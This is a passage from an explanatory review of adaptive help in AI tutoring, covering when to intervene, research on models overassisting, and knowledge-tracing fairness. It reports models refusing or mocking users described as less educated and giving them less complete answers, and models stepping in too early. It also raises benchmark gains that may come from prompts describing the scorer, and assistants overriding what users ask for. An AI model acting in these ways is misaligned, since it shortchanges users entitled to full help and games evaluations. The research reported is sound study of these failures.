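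Some questions also have answers that can't be worked out from a hint, such as a word the user has never learned. One of the stronger writers in the Korean study asked what "peak" was in English, got a hint, and was confused. CoMeT avoids this by answering such questions outright, without moving up the ladder. If the learner with the loop asks whether `range` includes its last number, the AI should say no.

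## Deciding when to step in without being asked

The rules for raising and reducing help work only if the user keeps replying. Suppose the learner makes the incorrect fix described earlier, starting the loop at 0, and moves on satisfied without asking anything. An assistant that waits for requests would never help. In a chat, stepping in unasked usually means pointing out a problem the user hasn't mentioned. Software that follows the work as it happens, such as a tutoring system or a code editor with a built-in AI, can also interrupt.

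### How well learners ask for help

People don't always ask for help when they need it, so an assistant can't always wait to be asked. In *Limitations of Student Control*, Aleven and Koedinger (2000) looked at how high-school students used the help in their geometry tutor, which offered hints on request and a glossary of theorems. Students rarely opened the glossary and tended to wait a long time before asking for a hint. When they did ask, they mostly skipped ahead to the most specific hints.

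The second habit is a form of help abuse, which means using help to avoid thinking. In one tutoring system, about 30% of students' actions were rapid clicks through hints. Some of these clicks may have been sensible, because a student who skips to the last hint, which gives the answer, and then studies it is using the exercise as a worked example. A student who copies the answer and moves on learns much less, but a count of clicks doesn't distinguish between the two.

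Asking a chatbot for help is harder than pressing a hint button, because the user has to write the question. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the learners who most need help often can't tell that they need it or explain what they need. The user who wrote "my loop print 9 number" at least described the symptom, but a weaker beginner might not have noticed that a number was missing.

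One remedy is to teach people to ask for help better. The Help Tutor, an addition to the geometry tutor, gave students immediate feedback when they used help badly. Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011) tested it in two classroom studies, and students' use of help improved in both. In the second study, with 67 students, the improvement lasted through the month after the researchers switched the Help Tutor off. But the students learned no more geometry than those without it. Perhaps asking for help better improves learning only when the hints are useful.

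*HelpCoach* (2026) describes a newer attempt, a chatbot add-on that checks each question a student writes and prompts them to make it more specific by naming the knowledge they lack and the kind of help they want. In a study of 40 college students learning web programming, those with the add-on asked more specific questions and remembered more than those who had only been trained in asking beforehand. The add-on may have improved retention where the Help Tutor did not because a chatbot's answer depends on how the question is worded, whereas a hint ladder gives the same hints however the student asks. The sample was small, though, and this kind of coaching starts only once the student has typed something.

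### When the tutor waits

The largest trial of an AI tutor that students had to open for themselves took place in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, in their existing remedial mathematics sessions. These students also had Khanmigo, the platform's AI tutor, which gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers. For most of the trial, they had to click an icon on the exercise page to open it. The other grades continued with their usual sessions, many of which also used practice software.

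Over the two school years from 2024 to 2026, the program raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 SD a year, and by 0.08 SD in the second year, when students practised more. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd or 53rd. Earlier research on Khan Academy would predict about the same gain from the same amount of practice without an AI.

Students rarely used the tutor, Khanmigo. Although 96% messaged it at least once in the second year, the median student did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions or clicks on ready-made prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. When Khanmigo asked one student what they noticed about a rectangle's rows and columns, the student demanded the answer, because they had already got the exercise wrong and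 saw no point in redoing it.

Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle was getting students to engage. Their trial can't show how much Khanmigo contributed, because the grades that received it also received a different practice program. Among students who had the program, those who mastered more skills each week gained more. Once the researchers accounted for skills mastered, how often students chatted with Khanmigo was almost unrelated to their gains. But students chose how much to practise and chat, so this is weak evidence about Khanmigo's effect.

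A more forward Khanmigo might not have done better. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. The window opened whether or not the student was struggling, so the change tested a more visible tutor rather than one that responded to mistakes. Students may also have avoided Khanmigo because it answered questions with more questions. If so, stepping in more often with the same kind of help could have annoyed them more.

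### Stepping in after a mistake

Three trials tested an AI tutor that acted on the student's work. Asher and colleagues used one question to decide who counted as weak at the task. Everyone had to write an equation for a rectangular enclosure beside a river, with 200 feet of fencing and no fence on the river side. The 470 people who got it right left the study, and 400 of those who got it wrong stayed for the lesson.

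They then practised on three similar problems, such as a fence with a gate in it. After each attempt, everyone got one of four kinds of feedback. In the last group, the AI tutor asked one small question at a time until the person corrected the equation, and gave the answer if they hadn't done so after six replies. It guided people to the right equation after 64% of their errors.

| Feedback after each attempt | Minutes of practice | Score on harder versions of the practised problems | Score on a problem combining several features |
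|---|---|---|---|
| The correct equation only | 6.8 | 41% | 46% |
| The equation and a general explanation | 6.8 | 48% | 41% |
| The same, plus an explanation of the person's own error | 7.3 | 42% | 36% |
| Guiding questions after each error | 13.3 | 54% | 42% |

On the harder versions, the group given guiding questions scored 9 points above the average of the two groups given explanations, the 0.24 SD gain mentioned earlier. A gap that large would appear by chance about 5 times in 100. The differences on the combined problem and on the one resembling the river problem could easily be chance. So the guidance seems to have made people better at the kinds of problem they practised but not at related ones.

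The extra time complicates the result, because in 13 minutes someone who saw only the correct equations could have practised nearly twice as many problems, and the trial had no group that did so. It also tested people straight after practice. However, people found the questions less frustrating than explanations (by 0.39 SD), although the researchers had predicted that the questions would feel more burdensome without improving scores. The questions also reduced the sense of effort and strain most for those who had scored lowest at the start, so guidance need not discourage beginners.

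The second trial, reported by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, involved more than 6,000 students in the same Tennessee school district. All of them used a mathematics platform with videos, exercises and worked solutions, and half also had an AI tutor that led them through their mistakes step by step. After a mistake, students with the AI tutor were more likely to get the next attempt right. They also spent about 1.6 minutes longer on each question in the first exercise and finished about one question fewer.

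Some of the students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so they couldn't just copy an answer and leave. Of these students, those with the AI scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on the test question for the first exercise, and no higher on a topic they hadn't practised. The gain is only marginally significant, but it came from a single class period and was about as large as the gain from practising the topic at all.

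Kotalwar and colleagues compared waiting with stepping in most directly. They had 117 adults solve calculus problems on paper with an AI tutor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One version received only what people typed, another could also see their paper through a phone camera when they asked for help, and the third watched throughout and could speak first. The third version pointed out more errors and gave more direct instructions.

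All three groups improved, and their final scores did not differ detectably. In an exploratory analysis, the version that spoke first may have helped those who knew least. With about 39 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Those who got help without asking for it mostly found it supportive, and about a third wanted it more often, but people can enjoy help that teaches them little.

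An assistant could also try to step in before the user makes a mistake. *Extending the Hint Factory for the Assistance Dilemma* (Maniktala, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes HelpNeed, a predictor built for a logic tutor. At the start of each step in a proof, HelpNeed used earlier students' work to predict whether the student was about to spend that step unproductively. If so, the tutor showed a hint without being asked. In a controlled study, students who got these hints avoided help less than the control group did, and on the test afterwards they wrote shorter proofs in less time.

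This is better evidence that unasked help can teach than the Khanmigo trial is, because the two groups here differed mainly in when hints appeared. But the predictor needs records of many students solving the same kind of problem. A tutoring system has those records, while a chatbot may be given a program that nobody has written before.

### Models that step in too early

A chatbot without such records has to judge for itself when someone needs help, and it seems inclined to step in early. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistants Overassist* with a simulated lesson. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays the student and writes out its reasoning on a problem. A stronger model plays the teacher and reads that reasoning 50 characters at a time, about eight words. After each piece, the teacher either waits or sends its one permitted message, which the student sees before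 continuing from that point. A third model marks the final answer.

In one experiment, four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, acted as teachers on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teachers stepped in on 90% of the problems, on average 18% of the way through the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone.

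In a second version, the teachers saw the whole attempt and whether the answer was right before deciding whether to step in. They stepped in on 54% of problems, close to the 57% the student got wrong without help, and on fewer than 3% of the problems it had solved. The teachers could therefore identify a failed attempt, but they didn't wait to see whether an attempt was failing.

Acting early also did some damage. About 25.5% of the early messages turned a wrong answer into a right one, but 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one. With the whole attempt in view, the share that turned a right answer into a wrong one fell to 1.2%.

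Teo and colleagues gave 30 of the brain teasers, with the same student's reasoning, to adults they recruited online to see whether ordinary people would behave differently from the models. The table compares these adults with the models when both saw the reasoning piece by piece.

| On 30 brain teasers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 94% | 74% |
| Average point at which they stepped in | 24% of the way through | 74% of the way through |
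| Stepped in when the student would have been right | 72% | 37% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 14.2% | 5.4% |

The clearest difference is in timing. The student solved only 6 of these 30 puzzles alone, so a teacher had good reason to step in on most of them. The people did so too, but only after letting the student get about three-quarters of the way. The 25 people had six puzzles each and were not chosen for teaching experience, so skilled tutors might act differently from both groups.

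The help also didn't carry over to new problems. The researchers gave the simulated student a related problem, along with the earlier problem and the teacher's message. Its accuracy was 2 percentage points lower in mathematics and 4 points lower in debugging than when it tackled the new problem from scratch, and 4 points higher in brain teasers. These differences are too small to matter much. Showing the student its own earlier attempt and the marking, without the teacher's message, made no real difference either. The simulated student may not learn from experience as people do, so the result is weak evidence about whether early help stops people learning.

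The simulation also leaves out some of the harm of interrupting, because a language model doesn't lose its train of thought or resent being corrected. The findings about when the teachers stepped in are more reliable, since they concern what the models themselves did. They held up when the teachers read longer pieces and when they were instructed to step in only if truly necessary. But the four teachers are no longer the newest models, and newer ones may wait longer before stepping in.

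Stepping in less is not always better, and a benchmark called TutorMoments tests for both too much help and too little. Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, started from 462 transcripts of online mathematics lessons between human tutors and American pupils in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers read 122 of them and marked about 1,500 moments when the tutor should have either made the problem easier to tackle or asked the pupil for harder thinking. The benchmark stops a transcript at one of these moments and has a language model take over as tutor for three replies, with another model playing the pupil. A scoring program then checks whether the model tutor did what the teachers thought was needed.

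Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) summarizes results for seven models on a tutoring benchmark that the research institute helped to build. With only a short instruction to tutor well, the models often gave too much support and rarely asked for harder thinking. All seven scored higher with a longer prompt that explained when to help and when to push. That prompt also described what the scoring program looked for, so some of the gain may come from knowing how they would be scored.

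The human tutors in the transcripts didn't score well either. They gave appropriate support in 46% of the moments that called for it, asked for harder thinking in 18% of the moments that called for that, and avoided over-helping half the time. These figures make the tutors look worse than they were, because the teachers were looking for moments when the tutoring could have gone better. Ai2 also reports that models with the longer prompt mostly pushed pupils by asking them to explain their answers, while human tutors were much more likely to stand back and let the pupil work alone, a difference the three scores don't measure.

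The two benchmarks also seem to disagree about whether instructions help. Telling a model to step in only when necessary changed little in the simulated lessons, while the longer TutorMoments prompt improved every model, possibly because it described which situations call for which response and the other prompt told models only to hold back. The simulated lessons also mainly measured the timing of help, while TutorMoments measured the kind of help.

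### What should trigger unasked help

An assistant can't know in advance how a user's attempt will end, so it has to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of interrupting. Let p be the chance that the user won't solve the problem alone, L what they lose if nobody steps in, and C the harm of interrupting someone who would have managed. Stepping in is worthwhile when p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C / (C + L).

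Suppose a user who stays stuck loses 20 minutes and a needless interruption wastes 5. The assistant should step in once the chance that the user needs help passes 5/25, or 20%. For someone who is trying to learn, a needless interruption also takes away practice. If that makes the interruption as bad as losing 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%. If a 5-minute interruption could stop the user from overwriting their only copy of a file that took five hours to make, the threshold falls below 2%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest an order of priority for responding to signs of trouble.

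The first reason to step in, and to do so at once, is a mistake that would do serious harm. If the learner's next program reads a file of marks, prints the averages and then saves its output under the same file name, it will destroy the marks. The assistant should warn the user immediately, even if they have asked only for hints, because they can learn the lesson without losing the file.

Repeated error is the next strongest sign. In the earlier knowledge-tracing example, one mistake after two right answers still left the estimate at 0.68, but a second in a row would lower it to 0.33. A single mistake by someone who seemed to know the skill may well be a slip that they will probably notice themselves, so the assistant can wait for a second. If the estimate is already low, the first mistake is enough reason to step in. Everyone in Asher's trial was in that position, because they had all failed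 a question on the topic before the lesson began.

Stalled progress is the weakest of these signs, because a person who has stopped typing may be thinking. Kotalwar and colleagues describe a programming assistant, Codellaborator, that made suggestions after a spell of inactivity, which some users found disruptive because they were still thinking. In another programming study they cite, people preferred an assistant that chose when to speak only if it spoke sparingly and spaced out its comments. Running the same unchanged program several times, or making an edit and then undoing it, is better evidence of being stuck than inactivity. An assistant that notices these signs can wait for a natural break, such as the end of a function, since interruptions disrupt people less between tasks than during them.

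Where an assistant works determines which of these signs it can see. In an ordinary chat, it can spot a serious mistake in code that the user pastes and notice when the same error comes back. It can infer almost nothing from a long gap between messages, because the user may have solved the problem or gone to lunch. A tool inside an editor can see far more, but watching that closely raises the privacy objections that *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) examines.

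The assistant's first comment can also be brief. In the LISP tutor experiment, students who only saw their faulty code in bold scored about as well as those whom the tutor stopped and corrected. For the learner whose loop now starts at 0, "Your loop now starts at 0. Did you mean it to?" would similarly point out the possible mistake without correcting it. The question takes a few seconds to answer if they did mean it, and leaves them to fix the loop themselves if they didn't. Only a serious mistake calls for a full explanation straight away. Nobody has tested this order as a whole, and the trials described here each cover at most one part of it.

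### Training an assistant to stop at a decision

Code-completion tools routinely step in unasked by suggesting the next lines as a programmer types, so the problem is mostly where to stop. A long suggestion may be right for nine lines and wrong in the tenth because it makes a choice that belonged to the programmer, who then has to find and fix that line. But an assistant that asked about every such choice would interrupt constantly.

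Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the decisions to the programmer. They base this on empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions affect what happens next. A programmer typing routine code has little empowerment, because the next few words are easy to predict. If the assistant writes that code, the programmer's next action is a real decision.

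The method needs only programs that people have already written. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the code that follows. It extends this stretch of code word by word, multiplying the probabilities, as long as the product stays above a fixed threshold. It then trains the assistant to produce that stretch and stop.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a programmer is about to write a loop. The model might give the text `for i in range(1, ` a probability of 0.7. The next item could be 10, 11 or the name of a variable, so even the most likely choice might have a probability of only 0.3, which would bring the probability of the whole suggestion down to 0.21. The assistant would learn to stop after the comma and let the programmer choose where the loop ends.

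Eighteen people compared this assistant with a strong alternative and preferred it 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. In a separate test, where a language model simulated the programmer, a small assistant trained this way had more than twice the success of the best alternative on coding problems.

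Both tests measured whether the assistant was useful to people writing programs, not what they learned. The threshold is also the same for every user, which suits some weak users badly. The engineer who came from R would get `for i in range(1, ` from the assistant, type 10 and end up with the original bug, so the assistant would still need a way to flag the error afterwards. A learner in the first week of a course needs to practise the routine part of the line, but the assistant would write that part for them because an experienced programmer would find it predictable.

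## Limiting the harm when the estimate is wrong

An assistant that treats everyone alike, as the code-completion assistant of Ellis and colleagues does, will suit some users badly, but one that adapts will sometimes misjudge the user. If it takes the engineer for a beginner, the engineer has to search a lesson on loops for one fact about `range`. If it takes the learner for an engineer and only points to the 10, the learner may stay stuck. An estimate based on a few messages can't avoid all such mistakes, so the assistant should also choose help that does little harm when the estimate is wrong.

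### Which mistake costs more

Tetzlaff and colleagues' meta-analysis gives a rough estimate of the harm from each mistake. On average, people who knew little learned 0.505 SD more with high support than with low support, so a novice given low support would learn roughly that much less. People who knew a lot learned 0.428 SD less with high support, so an expert given high support would learn roughly that much less.

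Let p be the chance that the user is a novice. High support is the better choice when p × 0.505 > (1 − p) × 0.428, or when p is above 0.428 / (0.505 + 0.428), about 0.46. The two mistakes do nearly equal harm, so the assistant can usually act on whichever estimate is more likely, and lean slightly towards more support when it can't tell. High support in this research mostly means guidance, such as worked examples and explanations, so an even chance that the user is a novice is a reason to explain how `range` counts, but not a reason to write their assignment for them.

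The assistant can also ask a question before choosing. Under the knowledge-tracing values used earlier, 30 users in 100 have the skill at the start, so a user has a 0.70 chance of being a novice. Giving everyone high support instead of low support gains an average of 0.225 SD (0.70 × 0.505 − 0.30 × 0.428).

Suppose instead that the assistant sets one exercise first. Of the 70 novices, 56 get it wrong, and so do 3 of the 30 who have the skill. The assistant gives those 59 people high support and the other 41 low support. The average gain is then (56 × 0.505 − 3 × 0.428) / 100, or about 0.27 SD. This is about 0.045 SD more than without the exercise, not counting the time the exercise takes, and would move an average student from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile.

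The value depends heavily on how unsure the assistant was at first. The table gives the average gains, in SD, compared with giving everyone low support.

| Chance that the user is a novice | High support for everyone | Ask first, then low support after a right answer | What the question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
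| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.36 | Nothing |

In the last row, a user who answers correctly still has a two-in-three chance of being a novice who guessed. Switching that user to low support would do more harm than good, so the assistant gains nothing by asking. With these guess and slip rates, one question can change the best choice only if the user's chance of being a novice is between about 0.10 and 0.79. At a 0.70 chance, a question that only one novice in twenty would guess correctly is worth about 0.10 SD instead of 0.045.

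These figures depend on dividing users into two groups, using an average effect for each, and treating users who lack one skill as if they knew little about the subject. They also depend on the assumption that the assistant picks one level of help and keeps to it. An assistant that adjusts its help as the user works should lose less by starting at the wrong level.

They also assume that the user wants to learn. If someone only wants a working program, an unneeded explanation might waste 10 seconds and a hint they can't use might waste 10 minutes. With those invented figures, fuller help is the better choice once the chance that they need it exceeds about 2%.

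### Worse answers for people who seem less able

The calculation assumes that the help is equally correct at either level. In practice, a model may give a worse answer to a user it takes to be less able, which helps neither a novice nor an expert.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put 1,817 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, with a short biography of the user before each question. On the 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. On the 1,000 school science questions, only Claude was clearly less accurate for the less educated users.

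Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. When the researchers read through the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users. In one, Claude called the question's terminology "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". But the biographies probably exaggerate the problem, because a language model wrote most of them and the researchers accept that such portraits tend towards caricature.

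Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, found a milder version in later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They put a description of the person asking before factual questions, and irrelevant details in it could lower accuracy. When the description suggested a low reading level, the answers were simpler and sometimes wrong.

Models from 2026 seem to have stopped refusing such users, but they still leave things out. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned 60 low-risk health questions, for example about age limits for the HPV vaccine, into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese. Some prompts used medical terms and a clear structure, and others asked for the same information in the looser wording of someone with low health literacy. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered every question, and two medically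 trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

However, the answers to the low-literacy wording omitted more of the key information and offered fewer concrete next steps. These gaps are hard for a user to notice because the answers read well and everything in them is true. A language model did most of the scoring, but its scores were within one point of the human raters' scores on almost every answer they both scored.

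Limited English has a comparable effect on writing tasks. This effect looked small earlier, at 0.04 to 0.14 points of reply quality per point of fluency. But across Zhou and colleagues' 34 open-weight models, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. A writer two points lower on the aspect of fluency that matters most would lose more than that.

Some of this loss may come from the request itself rather than from how models treat the person. Content, meaning how relevant and well developed the ideas in the request are, was one of the two aspects that mattered most, and a poorly developed request gives any model less to work with. The study also scored only the first reply. A user can ask again, but a less fluent writer then needs extra messages to get what a fluent one got at once.

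What users say about themselves can affect how often a model refuses them more than how they write does. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open-weight models to complete sentences on sensitive subjects such as religion and politics. Some users stated their race in standard English, while others didn't mention it but wrote the instruction in African American or Singaporean English. One of the models, Gemma 3, refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were White. This penalty almost disappeared when the instruction was in African American English instead.

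About 98% of the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so the word "refusal" makes the result sound worse than it was. The other model, Qwen3-VL, never refused. Haq and Saldías also wrote only one instruction for each dialect, so the result may depend on that wording. Race is also no evidence of skill. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a test with stated profiles will predict what happens to people who never describe themselves.

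In tutoring, a label can affect feedback more than the student's own work does. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on the same 600 eighth-grade essays, with and without a sentence about the writer. When the sentence said that the student was an English language learner, the models focused on spelling, verb tense and capital letters, and commented less on claims, evidence and reasoning. Students with a stated learning disability got more praise and simpler suggestions. The sentence often affected the comments about ten times as much as the student's real characteristics or the essay itself did.

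Tan and colleagues measured this by counting the words most typical of each kind of feedback. For English learners, the share of such words rose from 4.9% to about 8.7%. Some increase was inevitable because they had picked the words from the same feedback, but the shift in subject is clear from the words. English learners may well want help with grammar, but they are harmed by losing comments on the argument, which may have been the weaker part of the essay. When the researchers gave only a name that suggested race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

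A model may not misjudge users in a consistent direction. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose or write an explanation suited to a student with a stated background. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for disabled students than for non-disabled students, but the explanations it wrote for disabled students were simpler.

A model with no evidence about a user's ability may also overestimate it. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer who had written each one. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models did guess, they overwhelmingly chose a highly educated author. *DAIQ* asked for a guess, so it doesn't show that models make one in ordinary use. If they do, the first-week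 learner could get a reply meant for a graduate.

Of these findings, the loss of detail has the best support on recent models. The high refusal rate and the mockery were seen in Claude 3 Opus, and Xu and colleagues saw neither in a Claude model two years newer. The two tests are not quite comparable, because Xu's questions were all low-risk and came without biographies, whereas some of the refusals in 2024 were about topics such as weapons and nuclear power. The evidence on tutoring feedback comes from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, so it may not hold for current models either.

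### How a low estimate keeps itself going

A mistaken estimate matters more because the user's later work doesn't always correct it. An assistant that thinks a user is weak sets easier tasks and gives stronger hints, and success with those is little evidence of skill.

Suppose the assistant wrongly puts the chance that the engineer can read a file in Python at 0.10. On an unaided exercise, with the usual guess rate of 20% and slip rate of 10%, a right answer multiplies the odds that the engineer has the skill by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. After two right answers, the chance that the engineer is a novice falls to 0.31. High support is the better choice only when that chance is above 0.46.

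If the assistant gives so much help that 80% of novices would succeed, a right answer multiplies the odds that the user is skilled by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The engineer would then need 21 right answers in a row to bring the estimated probability of being a novice below 0.46. These counts leave out the learning step in knowledge tracing, which raises the skill estimate after every attempt and so eventually corrects one that is too low. A chatbot's stored note that someone is a beginner has no such step and could last as long as the memory does.

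A system often corrects an overestimate of the user's ability sooner than an underestimate, because the user fails. But a tutoring system stops setting exercises once it estimates that a student has mastered a skill, and after that it gets no more evidence. Research on the fairness of knowledge tracing has mostly studied this case.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated slow and fast learners who started with no knowledge of a skill. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning it at each exercise and fast learners a 30% chance. The researchers fitted one knowledge-tracing model to a mixture of the two, as a real tutor would, and used it to decide when each student could stop. They compared this with using a separate model for each group and with stopping after several right answers in a row.

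| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners who stopped without the skill | Fast learners who stopped without the skill | Average needless exercises (slow, fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0, 5.1 |
| A separate model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6, 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4, 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9, 9.8 |

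The shared model let down slow learners far more often, though it was still much fairer than giving everyone the same number of exercises. Separate models for each group nearly closed the gap because the simulated students learned in the all-or-nothing way that knowledge tracing assumes. In a second simulation, students improved a little with each exercise. Knowledge tracing marked them as having mastered the material when slow learners were getting about 49% of answers right and fast learners about 60%, and separate models didn't help.

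Results from real students are mixed. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024) tested the standard method on 5,856 students in an American school district who used MATHia, a commercial mathematics tutor. The method predicted their answers about equally well whatever their race, gender, family income or first language. But MATHia's designers have spent two decades adjusting its exercises to suit this method, so other products may do worse.

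*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four neural networks of the kind that has replaced the standard method in many systems. On 15.9 million answers from the mathematics platform Eedi, all four predicted less well for pupils who qualified for free school meals or similar support. The gap was about 0.02 on AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing, and was widest for the most accurate network. Two standard ways of retraining the networks to treat groups alike narrowed the gap only when they also made the predictions worse. The gap is small, and it doesn't show whether the networks rated poorer pupils too high or too low.

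Equally accurate predictions do not guarantee equal teaching. In *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) built a model that predicted the answers of two simulated groups equally well, with an AUC of 0.67 for both. When the model was used to decide how long each student should practise, both groups stopped after little more than 60 exercises, and one had learned 28.68% of the skills and the other 74.70%. With a correct model for each group, both learned about 96%, but the slower group needed 308 exercises and the other 105. Zambrano's reassuring result therefore shows that the predictions are even-handed, but not that the teaching is.

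All of this concerns tutoring systems with scored exercises. None of these studies followed a real person who was held back for weeks by an estimate that was too low, so the case for the loop rests on the arithmetic.

### Keeping a mistake small

The assistant can keep a separate estimate for each skill, so that a mistake about `range` doesn't also make it simplify its explanations of files or functions. But it then starts each new skill without evidence. Tschiatschek and colleagues address this by estimating how quickly a student learns and carrying that estimate from one skill to the next. Their model starts with several possible learning speeds and gives more weight to the ones that fit the student's answers.

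In their simulation with 20 skills, a tutor that took everyone for a fast learner taught slow learners only 64% of the skills. The adaptive model taught them 97%, using about as many exercises as a tutor that knew from the start that they were slow. It also taught fast learners 97%, in 120 exercises instead of the 184 that the tutor built for slow learners would have given them. With only one skill to teach, the adaptive model had little time to learn about anyone. A single chat is closer to that case, so a chatbot should hesitate to conclude from one problem that someone learns slowly.

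Estimates should also expire, because people forget things and learn others where the assistant can't see. A simple rule would move each stored estimate halfway back to its starting value every month. If a user's estimate for loops had fallen from a starting value of 0.30 to 0.05, it would be back at about 0.24 after two months, and the user could then show what they know with an answer or two. Poole-Dayan and colleagues worry that memory features may carry a chatbot's biases from one conversation to the next, and expiry would at least limit how long a wrong guess lasts. Facts the user has chosen to share, such as a preference for replies in Spanish, need not expire.

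The loop breaks only when the user gets a chance to show more ability than the assistant expects, for example through an occasional harder task set without hints. For a user with a 0.90 chance of being a novice, the ordinary question in the table was useless. A question that only one novice in twenty would guess correctly is informative enough, because a right answer cuts that chance to one in three. Almost nine in ten users with that 0.90 chance would get it wrong, though, so the assistant should set these tasks rarely, say that they are meant to be hard, and let people skip them. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest actively seeking information in a similar way, but leave it to future work.

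The remedy for the opposite mistake is to require more evidence before withdrawing help. In Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation, requiring five right answers in a row instead of three protected slow learners far better, but it gave everybody about five more needless exercises. A chat tutor could get similar protection with fewer needless exercises by using contingent help, which increases again as soon as the user fails.

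An assistant can also arrange its reply so that a wrong guess is easy to undo. When it takes a user to be weak, it can put a short answer before the longer explanation, so that an engineer mistaken for a beginner can stop after one line. When it takes a user to be capable, it can end with a specific offer, such as an example of how `range` counts. People who seldom ask for help will find that more useful than a general "let me know if you need anything else". Showing users the estimate would let them correct it directly.

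Finally, the facts should be the same for everyone. Akpinar and colleagues argue that a model may fit its phrasing and complexity to the user but should not change the factual content. Xu and colleagues instructed models to keep the medical content fixed, adapt only the language, and avoid empty reassurance and referrals to a doctor that explained nothing. This reduced the loss of information for most of the models, but the largest improvements were only about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, so an instruction is evidently not enough by itself.

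An assistant can also work without some of the information that misleads it. Panda and colleagues found that telling models not to guess when they lacked evidence greatly reduced their guesses about who was asking. A developer building a feedback tool can leave a student's background out of the prompt unless the feedback needs it, which would have prevented most of the effects Tan and colleagues found. A relevant trait should change only the parts of the reply it bears on, so a user's first language might change the language of the reply but not its content.

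## Giving the user a say in the help they get

An assistant can judge a user's ability correctly and still disagree with them about how much help they should get. For example, a student with an exam on Friday may want only the solution. If the assistant gives hints instead, it overrides the student's request because of its own view of what is good for them. Philosophers call this paternalism, and they disagree about when it is justified.

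### When holding back is paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by not doing it, when three conditions hold:

- it interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy
- the other person has not consented to it
- the first person does it only because they believe it will be good for the other

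Interference includes lying, imposing requirements, and withholding information the person has a right to have. An act can be interference even if the person doesn't object, because they may not know what is happening. An AI system's reason for acting may also come from its developer, through the system's instructions. The table shows how the conditions apply to four things an assistant might do with a user it takes to be weak.

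| Policy | Interferes? | Without consent? | Only for the user's good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the corrected line so that the user learns | Yes, if the user is entitled to it | Yes, unless they asked for hints | Yes, unless a school requires it |
| Leave things out without saying so | Yes, if the missing part would affect what they do | Yes, because they don't know | Usually |
| Add a lesson they didn't ask for | Barely, if they can skip it | Yes | Usually |
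| Write the line because they seem unable to | Yes, if they wanted to write it | Yes, unless they asked for the line | Sometimes |

The first policy is the hardest to classify because it isn't clear that anyone has a right to code from a chatbot. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money and leaves that child's share for a sibling to look after. The first child has no legal claim to the inheritance, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with their liberty. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to include interfering with someone's decisions against their will or without regard for what they value. By that definition, an assistant that could fix the loop at once but makes the engineer answer three questions first is acting paternalistically, whether or not it has to give them the code.

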